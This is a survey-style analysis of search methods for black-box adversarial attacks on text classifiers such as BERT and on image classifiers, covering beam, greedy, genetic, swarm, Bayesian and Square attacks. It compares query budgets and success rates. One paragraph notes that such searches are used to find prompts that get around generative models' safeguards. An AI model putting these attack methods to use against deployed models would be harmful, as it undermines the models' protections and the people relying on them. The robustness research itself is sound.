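A wider beam might not have matched the swarm on Yelp. With WordNet substitutes, widening the beam from one text to four raised success from 63.2% to 65.9%, and doubling it to eight raised success to 67.3%. If each further doubling added another 1.4 points, a beam that used as many queries as the swarm would reach about 70%, still below the swarm's 74.9%. This extrapolates from three beam widths, but the Yelp results are the best evidence in the benchmark that population-based search can find errors that beam search misses.

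On the texts that every search attacked successfully, beam search changed the fewest words. For BERT on Yelp with embedding substitutes, a beam of width eight changed an average of 3.2% of the words, compared with 3.4% for full greedy search and 6.9% for importance ranking by deletion. An attacker who wants to change few words might therefore prefer beam search even where swarm search succeeds more often.

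### What the query figures leave out

The benchmark averages query counts over successful attacks only. Suppose a search succeeds on 40 of 100 texts, using 800 queries on each, and stops without success on the other 60 after 2,000 queries each. Its reported average is 800, but it used 1,520 queries per text attempted and 3,800 per successful attack. The difference is greatest for searches that use many queries before stopping on a failed attack.

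Averaging query counts over only the successful attacks also makes a stronger search look less efficient. If it breaks the same easy texts as a weaker search and a few hard ones too, the hard texts raise its average.

Curves of success against query budget avoid both problems. Yoo and colleagues plotted them for budgets of up to 20,000 queries per Yelp review and 3,000 per short text. On both kinds of review, importance ranking did well with very few queries, but full greedy and beam search overtook it at larger budgets. The genetic algorithm and the particle swarm did worse. On SNLI, where the texts are very short, the benefit of ranking words didn't justify the queries it used, and other searches were more efficient from the start.

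The swarm's lead on Yelp therefore matters only to an attacker who can make tens of thousands of queries per review. Yoo and colleagues recommend importance ranking for long texts or when time is short, and beam search or the swarm otherwise.

### Changing each word only once

The benchmark's limit of one change per word restricts greedy and beam search more than population-based methods. Once greedy search changes "film" to "movie", it can't go back to "film" or try "picture". In a genetic algorithm, a child can inherit "film" from a parent that kept it, and a later mutation can change it to "picture". In particle swarm optimization, a particle can also restore a word by copying it from the best sentence that particle has found.

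All the searches could in principle reach the same texts, but only the population-based ones could correct early choices. The swarm's lead on Yelp may come from this ability rather than from keeping many candidates. Letting a single-candidate search revise its choices would be one way to test this.

Liu and colleagues built such a search. It starts from the original text and, at each step, considers three kinds of change:

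1. Replace a word that is still in its original form.
2. Restore a word that the search has already changed.
3. Exchange one of the chosen substitutes for another.

The search makes whichever change raises the score most and stops when no change raises it, so it always ends at a local optimum for these steps. The formal description also allows the search to restore a changed word and change a different one in the same step, as the three-word example required. But the number of queries per step that Liu and colleagues give is consistent only with swapping one substitute for another of the same word.

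The method was compared with the swarm and genetic algorithm attacks in their original settings, with the same substitutes and limits. IMDB contains long film reviews and SST-2 contains short ones. A BiLSTM is an LSTM that reads the text in both directions.

| Dataset and classifier | Population-based search | Its success (queries) | Local search's success (queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, BiLSTM | Swarm | 99.8% (3,613) | 99.9% (2,220) |
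| IMDB, BERT | Swarm | 94.8% (5,375) | 94.2% (4,332) |
| SST-2, BiLSTM | Swarm | 93.7% (1,269) | 94.1% (295) |
| SST-2, BERT | Swarm | 89.4% (1,642) | 89.6% (344) |
| SNLI, BiLSTM | Swarm | 72.8% (2,931) | 74.7% (246) |
| SNLI, BERT | Swarm | 76.4% (2,151) | 76.4% (233) |
| IMDB, LSTM | Genetic | 94.6% (2,257) | 99.3% (665) |
| SNLI, feed-forward network | Genetic | 33.8% (2,989) | 42.8% (128) |

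The local search matched the swarm and clearly beat the genetic algorithm, always with fewer queries. These results are unlikely to be due to chance, because Liu and colleagues ran each population-based search ten times on more than a thousand texts per setting, and its success rate varied little between runs. However, they overstate the savings. They claim a tenfold reduction in queries in six of the eight settings, but the table shows about that much or more in only three, all on SNLI. On IMDB with BERT, the local search saved less than a fifth of the queries.

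They also tested ordinary greedy search, which uses only the first kind of change, and found that it consistently succeeded less often. So being able to revise earlier choices helps, but a search doesn't need a population to do it.

This does not explain what happened on Yelp. Liu's texts had between 10 and 100 words, and a local search that tests every change at every step needs many more tests on longer texts. The savings were already small on IMDB, which had the longest texts in the comparison. A test on full-length Yelp reviews would show whether the swarm keeps any advantage over a search that can revise its choices.

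### How much of the swarm's success came from its substitutes

Zang and colleagues introduced particle swarm search for text together with word substitutes from HowNet. Their attack combining the two succeeded against BERT on 78.9% of SNLI pairs, while the genetic attack with its original substitutes succeeded on 44.3%. They also tested other combinations of substitutes and searches. The table gives the success rates against BERT for five of these.

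| Substitutes | Search | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Greedy by word importance | 73.0% | 64.6% | 52.7% |
| Synonyms | Genetic algorithm | 92.9% | 78.4% | 56.0% |
| Synonyms | Swarm | 96.2% | 80.9% | 62.6% |
| Sememes | Greedy by word importance | 80.5% | 74.8% | 66.3% |
| Sememes | Swarm | 98.7% | 91.2% | 78.9% |

On SNLI, replacing the genetic algorithm with the swarm adds 6.6 points when both use synonyms. Keeping the swarm and replacing synonyms with sememes adds 16.3 points. Greedy search with sememes also outperforms the swarm with synonyms. Sememes probably help because HowNet offers more substitutes, an average of 12.9 per word on SNLI compared with 3.1 for synonyms.

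Particle swarm search beats importance-ranked greedy search by wide margins, especially on IMDB. But Zang and colleagues didn't compare it with full greedy search or beam search, which are fairer baselines for a method that uses thousands of queries.

The published results for the genetic algorithm with sememes are unusable. All six figures are identical to those for the swarm with embedding substitutes, so at least one of the two sets is probably a copying mistake. The synonym results don't have this problem, and in them the swarm is 2.5 to 10.4 points ahead of the genetic algorithm across both classifiers.

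Zang and colleagues also call the swarm more efficient because it succeeded more often with the same number of rounds and candidates. But this doesn't show that it used fewer queries, because each candidate in the swarm takes many more queries per round, at least in Yoo's version.

A larger set of substitutes can raise the success rate by allowing changes that alter the meaning. Zang and colleagues asked people to classify 200 of each attack's altered SST-2 texts. When they loosened the genetic attack's limits on substitutes, its success rate against BERT rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but the share of successes that people still gave the original label fell from 74.5% to 56.5%. The share of texts with a valid attack, which is the product of these two rates, fell from about 49% to 47%. Against the BiLSTM, the same calculation gives a rise from 44% to 54%, so only part of the increase in success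 rate came from valid attacks.

The swarm's attacks on BERT were valid 72.0% of the time. People agreed with the original label for only 90.0% of the unaltered texts, so some of the disagreement is not due to the attacks.

### When exhaustive search would do

Alzantot and colleagues left their greedy baseline out of the SNLI comparison because it had no success within the limit on changed words. They took this as a sign that short sentences are hard to attack. Short sentences also make the search much easier to complete.

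The genetic algorithm attacked sentences that averaged nine words. It could change at most 25% of the words, or two in a nine-word sentence, and it considered up to four substitutes for each. That allows at most 36 ways to change one word and 576 ways to change two, so an attacker could test every permitted version of a nine-word sentence with at most 612 queries. The genetic algorithm could use several thousand queries. For sentences this short, an exhaustive search would also have shown how many of the failures were unavoidable, which can't be determined from the 70% success rate.

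The search space is also very small in the strictest part of Yoo's benchmark. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) reports that the benchmark's embedding rule leaves the average word in the vocabulary with only 0.72 substitutes, and other constraints remove some of these. A short review with five replaceable words and three substitutes for each has only 1,023 permitted variants. The swarm averaged more than twice that many queries on the short film reviews. Beam search, the genetic algorithm and the swarm all succeeded on 21.8% of those reviews, and had probably found nearly every error there was.

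Berger and colleagues tested attacks that do almost no searching. Their simplest baseline goes through the words in random order and tries one random substitute for each, keeping it if the score doesn't fall. It succeeded on 11.5% of the film reviews, with about five queries per review. A second version makes repeated passes through the text and may change a word more than once. The table compares its success rate on BERT with those of the usual searches, at three levels of strictness. The relaxed rules lower two similarity thresholds from 0.9 to 0.7.

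| Search on film reviews | Strict rules | Relaxed rules | No rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated random changes | 17.3% | 63.9% | 98.7% |
| Greedy by word importance (deletion) | 17.0% | 78.8% | 99.8% |
| Full greedy | 20.6% | 84.6% | 100% |
| Beam search, width 8 | 21.8% | 90.2% | 100% |
| Genetic algorithm | 19.4% | not reported | 99.6% |
| Swarm | 22.0% | not reported | 100% |

Almost any search method finds most of the few errors that exist under strict constraints, and every method succeeds without constraints because errors are so common. Berger and colleagues conclude that the benchmark tasks are too easy and the constraints too strict for meaningful research on search methods.

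Their subtitle, *Simple Heuristics Suffice for Adversarial Text Attacks*, overstates their results. Under the relaxed rules, beam search's success rate on the reviews was 26 percentage points higher than that of repeated random changes. On SNLI, the gap was about six points. Even with no rules, random changes replaced 37.5% of the words in a review, while full greedy search replaced 9.2%. The random method is therefore enough only when the attacker doesn't need the text to keep its meaning.

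The relaxed setting is the most informative of the three, but the results for it don't include the genetic algorithm or the swarm.

Berger and colleagues originally set out to test a different idea, borrowed from score-based attacks on images. Their method estimates which direction in the embedding would raise the loss, moves the word in that direction and picks the nearest real word. It had the highest success rate on SNLI under strict rules, at 21.2%, but on film reviews under relaxed rules its rate was only 60.5%, lower than that of importance ranking.

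Berger and colleagues' query counts for greedy and beam search under strict rules match Yoo's almost exactly, but their counts for the genetic algorithm are much higher. They report an average of 2,659 queries on film reviews and 1,329 on SNLI, compared with 516 and 78 in the original benchmark. The two groups used different scores to guide the search, but Berger and colleagues say that this made no difference. Whatever the cause, the genetic algorithm's query counts are less reliable than those of the deterministic searches.

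### Learning from earlier queries

Attackers can also save queries by making better use of the answers they already have. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021) keeps the usual approach of ranking words and then replacing them, but ranks them using an attention mechanism, which estimates how relevant each word is, and hashing, which groups similar inputs. The paper reports using 75% fewer queries on average than earlier attacks in the same search spaces, and a higher success rate when queries are limited.

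Importance ranking still settles the order of the words at the start. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, argue that this restricts the search severely. By their count, a greedy attack on 20 words with 10 substitutes each considers at most 201 texts, out of about 670 quintillion. (Those 201 depend on the model's answers, so no permitted text is out of reach in advance.)

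Their alternative is Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the classifier's scores:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to the texts queried so far. This gives a predicted score for any other text and a measure of how uncertain the prediction is.
2. Choose the next texts to query, taking both the prediction and the uncertainty into account.
3. Add the new scores and repeat until the classifier makes an error.
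4. Look for another error with fewer changed words.

The Gaussian process needs a measure of how similar two texts are. Lee and colleagues use

$$K(s, s') = \sigma^2 \prod_{i \,:\, s_i \neq s'_i} e^{-1/\beta_i},$$

where the product runs over the positions at which the two texts have different words. If $\beta_i$ is small, changing word $i$ makes two texts very dissimilar, so their scores may differ a lot. With $\beta_i = 0.5$, one different word cuts the similarity to 14% of its maximum, and with $\beta_i = 10$ it only falls to 90%. The attack estimates these values from the scores, so its view of which words matter keeps changing as it learns more.

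The computation needed to fit the model grows with the cube of the number of queries. The attack therefore works on one block of neighbouring words at a time and fits the model to a varied sample of past queries. Lee and colleagues report higher success rates, fewer queries and fewer changed words than earlier methods in all their experiments on text and protein sequences.

Like a population-based search, this attack stores many past candidates, but it uses them to predict scores instead of recombining them. A genetic algorithm keeps only its current generation and discards the information gained from other candidates, which may partly explain why it needs so many queries.

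Other attacks combine local search with a population. *TextHacker* (2022) describes a decision-based attack that improves each candidate by local search and then recombines the results to escape local optima. The attack also uses its history to estimate which words matter. If such a hybrid beats a plain genetic algorithm, the improvement could come from the local search, the history or both, so the result wouldn't show that the population was necessary.

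### Genetic search against explanations

The results so far concern attacks that change a classifier's label. Burger and Walter instead compared genetic and greedy search in attacks on LIME, a method that explains a prediction by listing the words that influenced it most. The attacker tries to change this list while keeping the predicted label and as much of the text as possible.

The comparisons used tweets of about 11 words and descriptions of medical symptoms of about 29 words. An attack succeeded if the similarity between the old and new explanations fell below a threshold. Nine similarity measures, four thresholds and two datasets gave 72 comparisons. The genetic algorithm had the higher success rate in 40 of them and greedy search in 14, with 18 ties. One of the largest gaps was on the symptom descriptions, where the genetic algorithm succeeded on 45% and greedy search on 9% under one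 measure at the strictest threshold.

These results favour the genetic algorithm, but the evidence is weaker than the count suggests. Each comparison involved only about 20 texts, so a single text can account for a difference of a few percentage points. All 72 comparisons also drew on the same small sets. The two searches don't seem to have been run on the same number of texts either. On the tweets, the published rates are consistent with 17 texts for the genetic algorithm and 20 for greedy search.

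The genetic algorithm was small, with ten candidates and ten generations, but still took about 3.5 times as long as greedy search. Burger and Walter didn't give greedy search the same amount of time, which they could have done by widening it into a beam or restarting it from another word. Their greedy search also fixed the order of the words in advance, as importance ranking does.

The main aim was to find smaller changes, and the results on this are mixed. In successful attacks, the genetic algorithm and greedy search usually changed a similar share of the words. But the genetic algorithm succeeded on more texts, so its results may include texts that needed larger changes. The smallest successful change on any text gives some support to the genetic algorithm. On the symptom descriptions, under one measure at the strictest threshold, it was three words for the genetic algorithm and seven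 for greedy search.

### Newer models

Most of the classifiers in these comparisons are BERT models or older, simpler networks. BERT dates from 2018 and is far smaller than the language models of 2026. The 2025 BeamAttack comparison used RoBERTa, a newer but closely related model.

The rankings may not hold on stronger models. A more robust classifier has fewer errors within the same limits, and on images PGD missed the most in such cases, so wider searches could become more useful. But larger models also tend to cost more per query, which makes a 20,000-query search harder to justify.

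Researchers have also used greedy, evolutionary and random searches to find prompts that make generative models produce output their developers tried to prevent. Success is harder to judge than with a classifier, because a person or another model has to decide whether the output counts. Results from searches that use different judges are therefore not directly comparable, even with the same query budget, and how searches rank on text classifiers is a poor predictor of how they will rank on generative models.

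## Comparisons on images when every pixel may change

On text, a local search that could revise its choices did as well as a particle swarm. The search space is much larger for images, where the attacker can change between 784 and 268,203 pixel values in the experiments below. Researchers have claimed that genetic and other population-based attacks need far fewer queries on images, but the savings shrink or disappear when the search they are compared with makes the same kind of changes to the image.

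### GenAttack and ZOO

Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, used a genetic algorithm to attack image classifiers. They reported that it needed 237 times fewer queries than ZOO, an earlier score-based attack, on the ImageNet classifier Inception v3. Their table gives medians of 11,081 queries for GenAttack and 2,611,456 for ZOO, a ratio of 236. The ratios were larger on MNIST (2,126) and CIFAR-10 (2,568).

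In these targeted attacks, the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance. GenAttack uses the same cycle of selection, crossover and mutation as the genetic attack on text. It starts with six copies of the image, each with different random noise. A copy's score is the log-odds of the target class, which is the logarithm of the ratio of that class's probability to the total probability of all other classes. Mutation adds noise to randomly chosen pixel values in a child and clips them to the perturbation limit.

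The crossover formula printed in the paper favours the worse parent, though the software may do something else. The formula takes a share $F_1/(F_1+F_2)$ of the pixel values from the first parent, where $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the parents' scores. Until the attack succeeds, the target class has less than half the probability, so every score is negative. If the target's probability is 10% for one parent and 1% for the other, their scores are −2.2 and −4.6, and the better parent supplies only 32% of the values.

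ZOO estimates the gradient one pixel value at a time, using two scores per value. A full gradient for Inception v3 would take 536,406 queries, so ZOO usually adjusts a value as soon as it has estimated its slope. It also searches a coarser version of the image and concentrates on the values that seem most important. It still used a median of 2.6 million queries, enough for fewer than five full gradients.

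GenAttack's advantage over ZOO doesn't show that it escaped local optima. ZOO is a black-box version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which follows exact gradients. In the same tests, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on every image, while ZOO succeeded on only 18 of 100 ImageNet images. If local optima had stopped ZOO on the other 82, they should have stopped many of the Carlini-Wagner runs too. ZOO's problem was the number of queries it used for each gradient estimate.

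NES is a stronger baseline because it estimates the gradient from random directions. Alzantot and colleagues found that GenAttack used 25% fewer queries than the published NES median of 14,737, on the same classifier with the same limit.

That smaller advantage depended on two additions to the genetic algorithm. On ImageNet, GenAttack evolves the noise on a coarse grid and enlarges it to fit the image, and it makes smaller and rarer mutations when progress stalls. Without these additions, its median was 97,493 queries, 6.6 times as many as NES, which ran at full resolution. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2026) later ran NES on a coarse grid too, and the median for NES fell to 7,651 queries. The comparison is rough, because the later paper used different images and 1.7% of its attacks had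 not succeeded after 100,000 queries, but it gives no evidence that the genetic algorithm was the more efficient search.

Against a defence that compresses images with JPEG, GenAttack succeeded on 89% of ImageNet images and ZOO on none. This is another example of gradient masking. JPEG rounds away small changes, so the two scores ZOO compares are often identical, but GenAttack's larger changes survive the rounding.

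GenAttack also used very few candidates. In tests on 20 images, larger populations finished in fewer rounds but used more queries, and Alzantot and colleagues settled on six. By the calculation used earlier for a population of 60, a population of six loses more than 97% of its initial diversity after 20 rounds through chance alone. The median attack on CIFAR-10 lasted about 134 rounds. For most of that time, the six candidates were probably closely related and differed mainly by recent mutations, so GenAttack was close to improving a single candidate through random changes.

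### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, used a single candidate from the start:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour channel up or down by the full limit, at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. In each colour channel, move the whole square to the upper or lower limit, at random.
3. Query the model and keep the change if the margin between the correct class and the best wrong class improves.
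4. Return to step 2, using smaller squares as the attack goes on.

On an image 224 pixels wide, the squares shrink from 50 pixels to 3 over 10,000 queries. Like the block-wise local search described earlier, the attack uses only the two ends of each value's permitted range. But its squares can appear anywhere rather than only on a fixed grid, and new squares can partly overwrite old ones, so the attack can revise earlier choices.

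Andriushchenko and colleagues compared the Square Attack with attacks that used CMA-ES on a fixed grid of tiles. With a limit of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries, both the Square Attack and the best CMA-ES version succeeded on every image against ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier. The Square Attack averaged 73 queries and CMA-ES averaged 270. On Inception v3, the Square Attack failed on 0.3% of images and CMA-ES on 0.8%.

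The choice of squares explains much of this result. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed the same number of pixels at scattered positions, with an independent sign for each value, the attack still kept one candidate and succeeded on every image. But it needed an average of 401 queries instead of 73, more than CMA-ES needed. They suggest that squares work well because convolutional networks apply their filters to small square patches. They prove that, for a given area, a shape as close as possible to a square contains the largest number of complete patches.

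A better test would give one candidate and a population the same tiles. Laurent Meunier's group, which published the CMA-ES attack in 2019, also tried a search that adds heavy-tailed random noise to one candidate and keeps the result if it is better. In the figures that Roith and colleagues reprint, the single candidate used fewer queries than CMA-ES on all three classifiers tested, for example 218 compared with 270 on ResNet-50. But it failed on 2.7% of images for Inception v3, compared with 0.8% for CMA-ES, so the extra samples seem to have helped on a small share of hard images. The Square Attack then beat both methods with one candidate and better moves.

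The Square Attack also did well where PGD had found many weak local maxima. On the two logit-pairing defences for handwritten digits, PGD with large steps and 10,000 restarts had cut accuracy to 4.1% and 5.0%. A single run of the Square Attack, with at most 20,000 queries, cut it to 6.1% and 2.6%. PGD could take two million gradient steps per image, 100 times the Square Attack's query limit. A square can move hundreds of pixel values from one end of their range to the other at once, so the attack can cross a valley in the loss without keeping a second candidate.

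Square Attack is not guaranteed to find the global optimum. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a variant with independent signs eventually reaches points where the gradient is almost zero, but these can be poor local optima. The proof also assumes a smooth loss and ignores the perturbation limit.

### How consensus-based optimisation works

Consensus-based optimisation (CBO) is a population method with a stronger mathematical theory than most. It moves a set of candidates, called particles, towards a weighted average of their positions. For an attacker who wants a high loss, this consensus point is

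$$c = \frac{\sum_i x_i\, e^{\alpha L(x_i)}}{\sum_i e^{\alpha L(x_i)}}.$$

If $\alpha$ is zero, $c$ is the ordinary average. If $\alpha$ is very large, $c$ is almost the same as the best particle. In the version that Roith and colleagues used, each particle then moves to

$$x_i - \tau (x_i - c) + \sigma\sqrt{\tau}\,(x_i - c) \odot \xi_i,$$

where $\xi_i$ is Gaussian noise and $\odot$ means that each pixel value has its own noise. The particle therefore explores widely in the pixel values where it disagrees with the consensus, and hardly at all where it agrees. Finally, the attack moves any value outside the perturbation limit back to the nearest permitted one.

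In the one-dimensional example, suppose one particle is on the weaker peak at 0.5 and another is at −0.65, where the loss is −0.04. With $\alpha = 100$, the consensus point is −0.647, very close to the second particle. Roith and colleagues set $\tau$ to 1.3 and $\sigma$ to 1, so the first particle overshoots the consensus point and reaches −0.99 before noise is added. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.31, and after clipping, the particle lands among the errors about 60% of the time.

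A small $\alpha$ would be much less useful here, because with $\alpha = 10$ the consensus point falls at −0.24, in the valley between the two particles, where the loss is −0.46. The attack adjusts $\alpha$ as it runs.

CBO becomes very similar to NES after two changes. Every particle jumps exactly onto the consensus point, and the noise then has a fixed width $s$ instead of depending on the distance. This version, consensus hopping, has a single centre, like NES. Roith and colleagues prove that with infinitely many particles, a smooth loss and small noise, each round moves the centre by approximately

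$$\alpha s^2\, \nabla L(c),$$

which is an ordinary gradient step. In their experiments, NES and consensus hopping performed almost identically. On CIFAR-10, for example, they averaged 1,822 and 1,833 queries.

The original CBO behaves differently because its particles can stay far apart. In a test with only two dimensions, it found the global optimum of the Rastrigin function, a standard test function with a regular pattern of local optima, while NES and consensus hopping stopped at a weaker optimum.

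### Where consensus-based optimisation does well

In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 0.05, CBO averaged 494 queries, a simplified form of CMA-ES 840 and NES 1,822. All three succeeded on every image. NES needed the most queries, but local optima never made it fail.

The next table gives results for untargeted attacks on ImageNet, in which any wrong class counts as a success. The limit was again 0.05, with up to 10,000 queries per image. NES, CMA-ES and plain CBO all searched a coarse grid. The averages cover only successful attacks. The figures for CMA-ES and the Square Attack come from the papers that introduced those attacks, which used different samples of images.

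| Attack | Failures, Inception v3 | Queries, Inception v3 | Queries, ResNet-50 | Queries, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1.6% | 1,388 | 1,044 | 729 |
| CMA-ES | 0.8% | 630 | 270 | 219 |
| CBO | 1.5% | 417 | 250 | 140 |
| CBO with square moves | 1.2% | 227 | 96 | 40 |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 73 | 31 |

CBO used far fewer queries than NES but failed on nearly the same share of images. If NES had often been stuck at local optima that CBO could escape, NES should have failed on clearly more images.

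The fourth row is the most useful for judging whether a population is necessary. Roith and colleagues replaced CBO's noise with random squares, sized and positioned by the Square Attack's rules, and used ten particles. This cut queries by almost half on Inception v3 and by more on the other two classifiers. But the Square Attack, with one candidate, still used fewer queries. If failed attacks count as 10,000 queries each, the averages on Inception v3 are 344 for CBO and about 226 for the Square Attack.

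To test whether the particles helped one another, they removed the pull towards the consensus point, so that each particle searched alone. The attack then needed more queries on a sample of 50 images. The test shows that sharing information is better than dividing the queries among isolated searches, but not that dividing them is better than spending them all on one search, as the Square Attack does.

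### Where it does badly

Targeted attacks on ImageNet are harder because the attacker must reach one particular class out of a thousand. Each attack could use up to 100,000 queries. Roith and colleagues say that CBO performed worst in this setting, but their results are more mixed.

| Classifier | Failures, NES | Failures, CBO | Average queries, NES | Average queries, CBO | Median queries, NES | Median queries, CBO |
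|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 1.7% | 3.5% | 10,164 | 14,478 | 7,651 | 7,800 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8% | 0.9% | 5,931 | 6,321 | 5,305 | 3,730 |
| VGG-16 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 4,662 | 3,591 | 4,234 | 2,239 |

CBO was clearly worse than NES only on Inception v3. On ResNet-50, it was faster on a typical image but much slower on the hard ones, which raised its average. Its slowness on hard images is the opposite of what the argument about local optima implies, since a diverse population should help most on them.

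CMA-ES did better on Inception v3, where Meunier's group reported no failures and an average of 6,662 queries, the best result for an evolutionary method in these comparisons. It is hard to say how much using a population contributed, because CMA-ES also learns which changes go together, and the group's simplified version, which learns much less about this, failed on 6% of images.

Roith and colleagues offer a plausible reason for CBO's trouble. In a two-dimensional example, the only errors lay in a small area at the edge of the permitted region. An average of points inside a box is also inside it, so the consensus point kept pulling the particles away from the edge. Successful perturbations of real images also have most of their values at or near the limit. NES doesn't have this problem because it steps in the estimated uphill direction and can continue until it reaches the edge.

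CBO did much worse when the attacker changed the image's low-frequency patterns under a limit on the perturbation's overall length. On Inception v3, it succeeded on 19.6% of images, compared with 68.7% for NES. Changing one frequency at a time raised CBO's success to 59.1%. SimBA, an attack that keeps one candidate and adds or subtracts one frequency at a time, reached 86.9%. SimBA's figure is not quite comparable because its perturbations averaged 4.6 in length, while the others had a limit of 3.

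The paper also claims that CBO can beat gradient attacks on Madry's public MNIST network, but CBO beat only a weak version of PGD. With a million queries per image, CBO cut the network's accuracy to 88.53%, while the PGD attack in the comparison left it at 89.62%. The tuned PGD attack described earlier had cut it to 88.21%, and the Square Attack, also with a million queries, cut it to 88.25%.

### Success before the search begins

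Some attacks succeed on their first random guess, and those successes don't measure how well the attacks search. On VGG-16, the Square Attack's median was a single query, so the random stripes it starts with were enough to fool the classifier on at least half the images. Starting with ordinary random noise instead raised the attack's average on ResNet-50 from 73 queries to 91.

CBO gets a similar benefit. Its median on VGG-16 was ten queries, which is how many it uses in one step. So for at least half of the images, one of the first ten random patterns seems to have succeeded. NES needs about 50 queries for each gradient estimate, and its median was 154. Some of CBO's advantage over NES may come from trying coarse random patterns first, which anyone could do before starting NES.

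Random guesses matter even more in Zarzecki and Arabas's comparison of seven population-based optimisers. BlackboxBench, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2025, compares many black-box attacks, but Zarzecki and Arabas argue that it leaves the effect of the optimiser under-explored. They gave each optimiser 500 candidates and up to 500 rounds, and used the default settings of a public software library. The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.2, without a penalty for large perturbations and with a penalty weight of 0.1. SHADE, JADE and SADE are versions of differential evolution that adjust their own settings, and INFO moves its candidates using weighted averages.

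| Optimiser | No penalty | Penalty 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 57.1% | 97.4% |
| SHADE | 55.8% | 89.6% |
| JADE | 54.6% | 81.8% |
| Differential evolution | 59.7% | 74.0% |
| SADE | 55.8% | 66.2% |
| Grey Wolf Optimizer | 10.4% | 62.3% |
| INFO | 53.3% | 53.3% |

The paper also gives the average count at which each optimiser first succeeded. Without a penalty, that count was exactly 1.0 on CIFAR-10 for every optimiser with any successes, at every perturbation limit. It's unclear whether the count refers to queries or rounds, but either way the initial random noise seems to have been enough. The perturbation sizes also suggest this, since successful perturbations from the genetic algorithm and INFO averaged 0.111, close to the typical size of 0.115 per pixel value for uniform noise between −0.2 and 0.2.

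If so, the column without a penalty mostly measures how vulnerable the classifier is to noise. It is strange that up to 499 further rounds added nothing when the optimisers only had to raise the loss, yet a penalty on large changes lifted the genetic algorithm to 97.4%. Zarzecki and Arabas suggest that a moderate penalty guides the population towards smaller perturbations that still cause errors. The runs without a penalty may also have stopped early, or the software may have handled them differently.

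With the penalty, INFO's count stayed at 1.0 and its success rate did not change. Zarzecki and Arabas liken INFO to a greedy local search, but it used 500 candidates, as the other methods did. The 44-point gap between INFO and the genetic algorithm is therefore not evidence that population-based search beats local search. The smaller gaps are also uncertain. The success rates are consistent with a sample of only 77 images, which would mean that the genetic algorithm broke six more images than SHADE.

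The tables don't compare the optimisers with a gradient attack, random search or restarted local search. The limits of 0.1 and 0.2 are also unusually loose, at more than three and six times the usual 8/255. With the tightest limit, 0.01, no optimiser succeeded on more than 5.2% of CIFAR-10 images or on any ImageNet image.

### Do different end points mean different optima?

Zarzecki and Arabas chose population methods because repeated runs of their local search had ended at different perturbations, with different objective values. The search has two phases:

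1. Pick a random pixel value and raise it by a fixed amount. Keep the change if the objective does not fall. Repeat until the model makes an error.
2. Go through the changed values one at a time and lower each as far as possible while the model still makes an error.

A small example shows how this can happen on a linear model, as mentioned earlier. Suppose the model sees two pixels, which the attacker can change by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, each between −1 and 1. The model makes an error once $\delta_1 + \delta_2$ reaches 1, and the probability of the correct class is

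$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\delta_1 + \delta_2 - 1}}.$$

The objective is $-\ln p - 0.1(\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2)$, with the same penalty weight as in the table. Raising either pixel within the permitted range always improves this objective, so its only local optimum is at (1, 1), where its value is 1.11.

If the search now raises a random pixel by 0.25 at each step, it stops after four steps at (1, 0), (0.75, 0.25), (0.5, 0.5), (0.25, 0.75) or (0, 1), depending on the seed. The second phase changes nothing, because lowering either pixel would remove the error. The runs also differ in quality, since the objective is 0.59 at (1, 0) and 0.64 at (0.5, 0.5). None of the five points is a local optimum of the objective, because raising any pixel still below 1 would improve it.

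The search never checks whether another change would improve the objective. It also can't lower a pixel value below the original, so it never searches half of the permitted range. Even if a run ended at the best point it could reach, lowering some pixels below their original values might still improve the objective.

A more convincing test would continue each run until no single change in either direction improved the objective before comparing the end points. The conclusion may still be right. The exact solutions for small networks showed that real classifiers can have several optima of different strengths, but this experiment adds little to that evidence.

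### GreedyPixel

Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GreedyPixel*, make nearly the opposite claim to the usual one. They say that a greedy search can avoid the local optima that trap gradient attacks. Their method works on one pixel at a time:

1. Rank the pixels by the size of their gradients on a substitute model that the attacker owns.
2. Take the next pixel in the ranking. Try all eight ways of moving its red, green and blue values to the upper or lower limit.
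3. Keep the best of the eight if it improves the margin on the real model.
4. Stop at the first error. Otherwise, go on to the next pixel, and start again from the top after the last one.

This search can cross some valleys that stop a gradient attack. In the one-dimensional example, it would test −1 and 1 and immediately find the global optimum at −1.

Wang and colleagues go further and claim that repeated passes approach the global optimum. That doesn't follow, because two pixels may have to change together. Suppose two grey pixels can each be at the lower or upper limit, with these margins, where a positive number means an error:

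| | Second pixel low | Second pixel high |
|---|---|---|
| **First pixel low** | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| **First pixel high** | −0.4 | 0.2 |

If the search reaches the point where both pixels are low, changing either one alone makes the margin worse, so every further pass will test and reject the same changes. The paper also says that after one complete pass, no single-pixel change can improve the result. That isn't guaranteed either, because changing a later pixel can make a different value better for an earlier one.

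The attack works well on small images. With a limit of 4/255, it fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier on every image it attacked, using an average of 1,997 queries, enough to test about 250 pixels. The best of the seven optimisers that Zarzecki and Arabas tested reached a success rate of 81.8% with a limit of 0.1, which is more than six times as large. They attacked a different classifier, but the gap suggests that their optimisers are not strong attacks.

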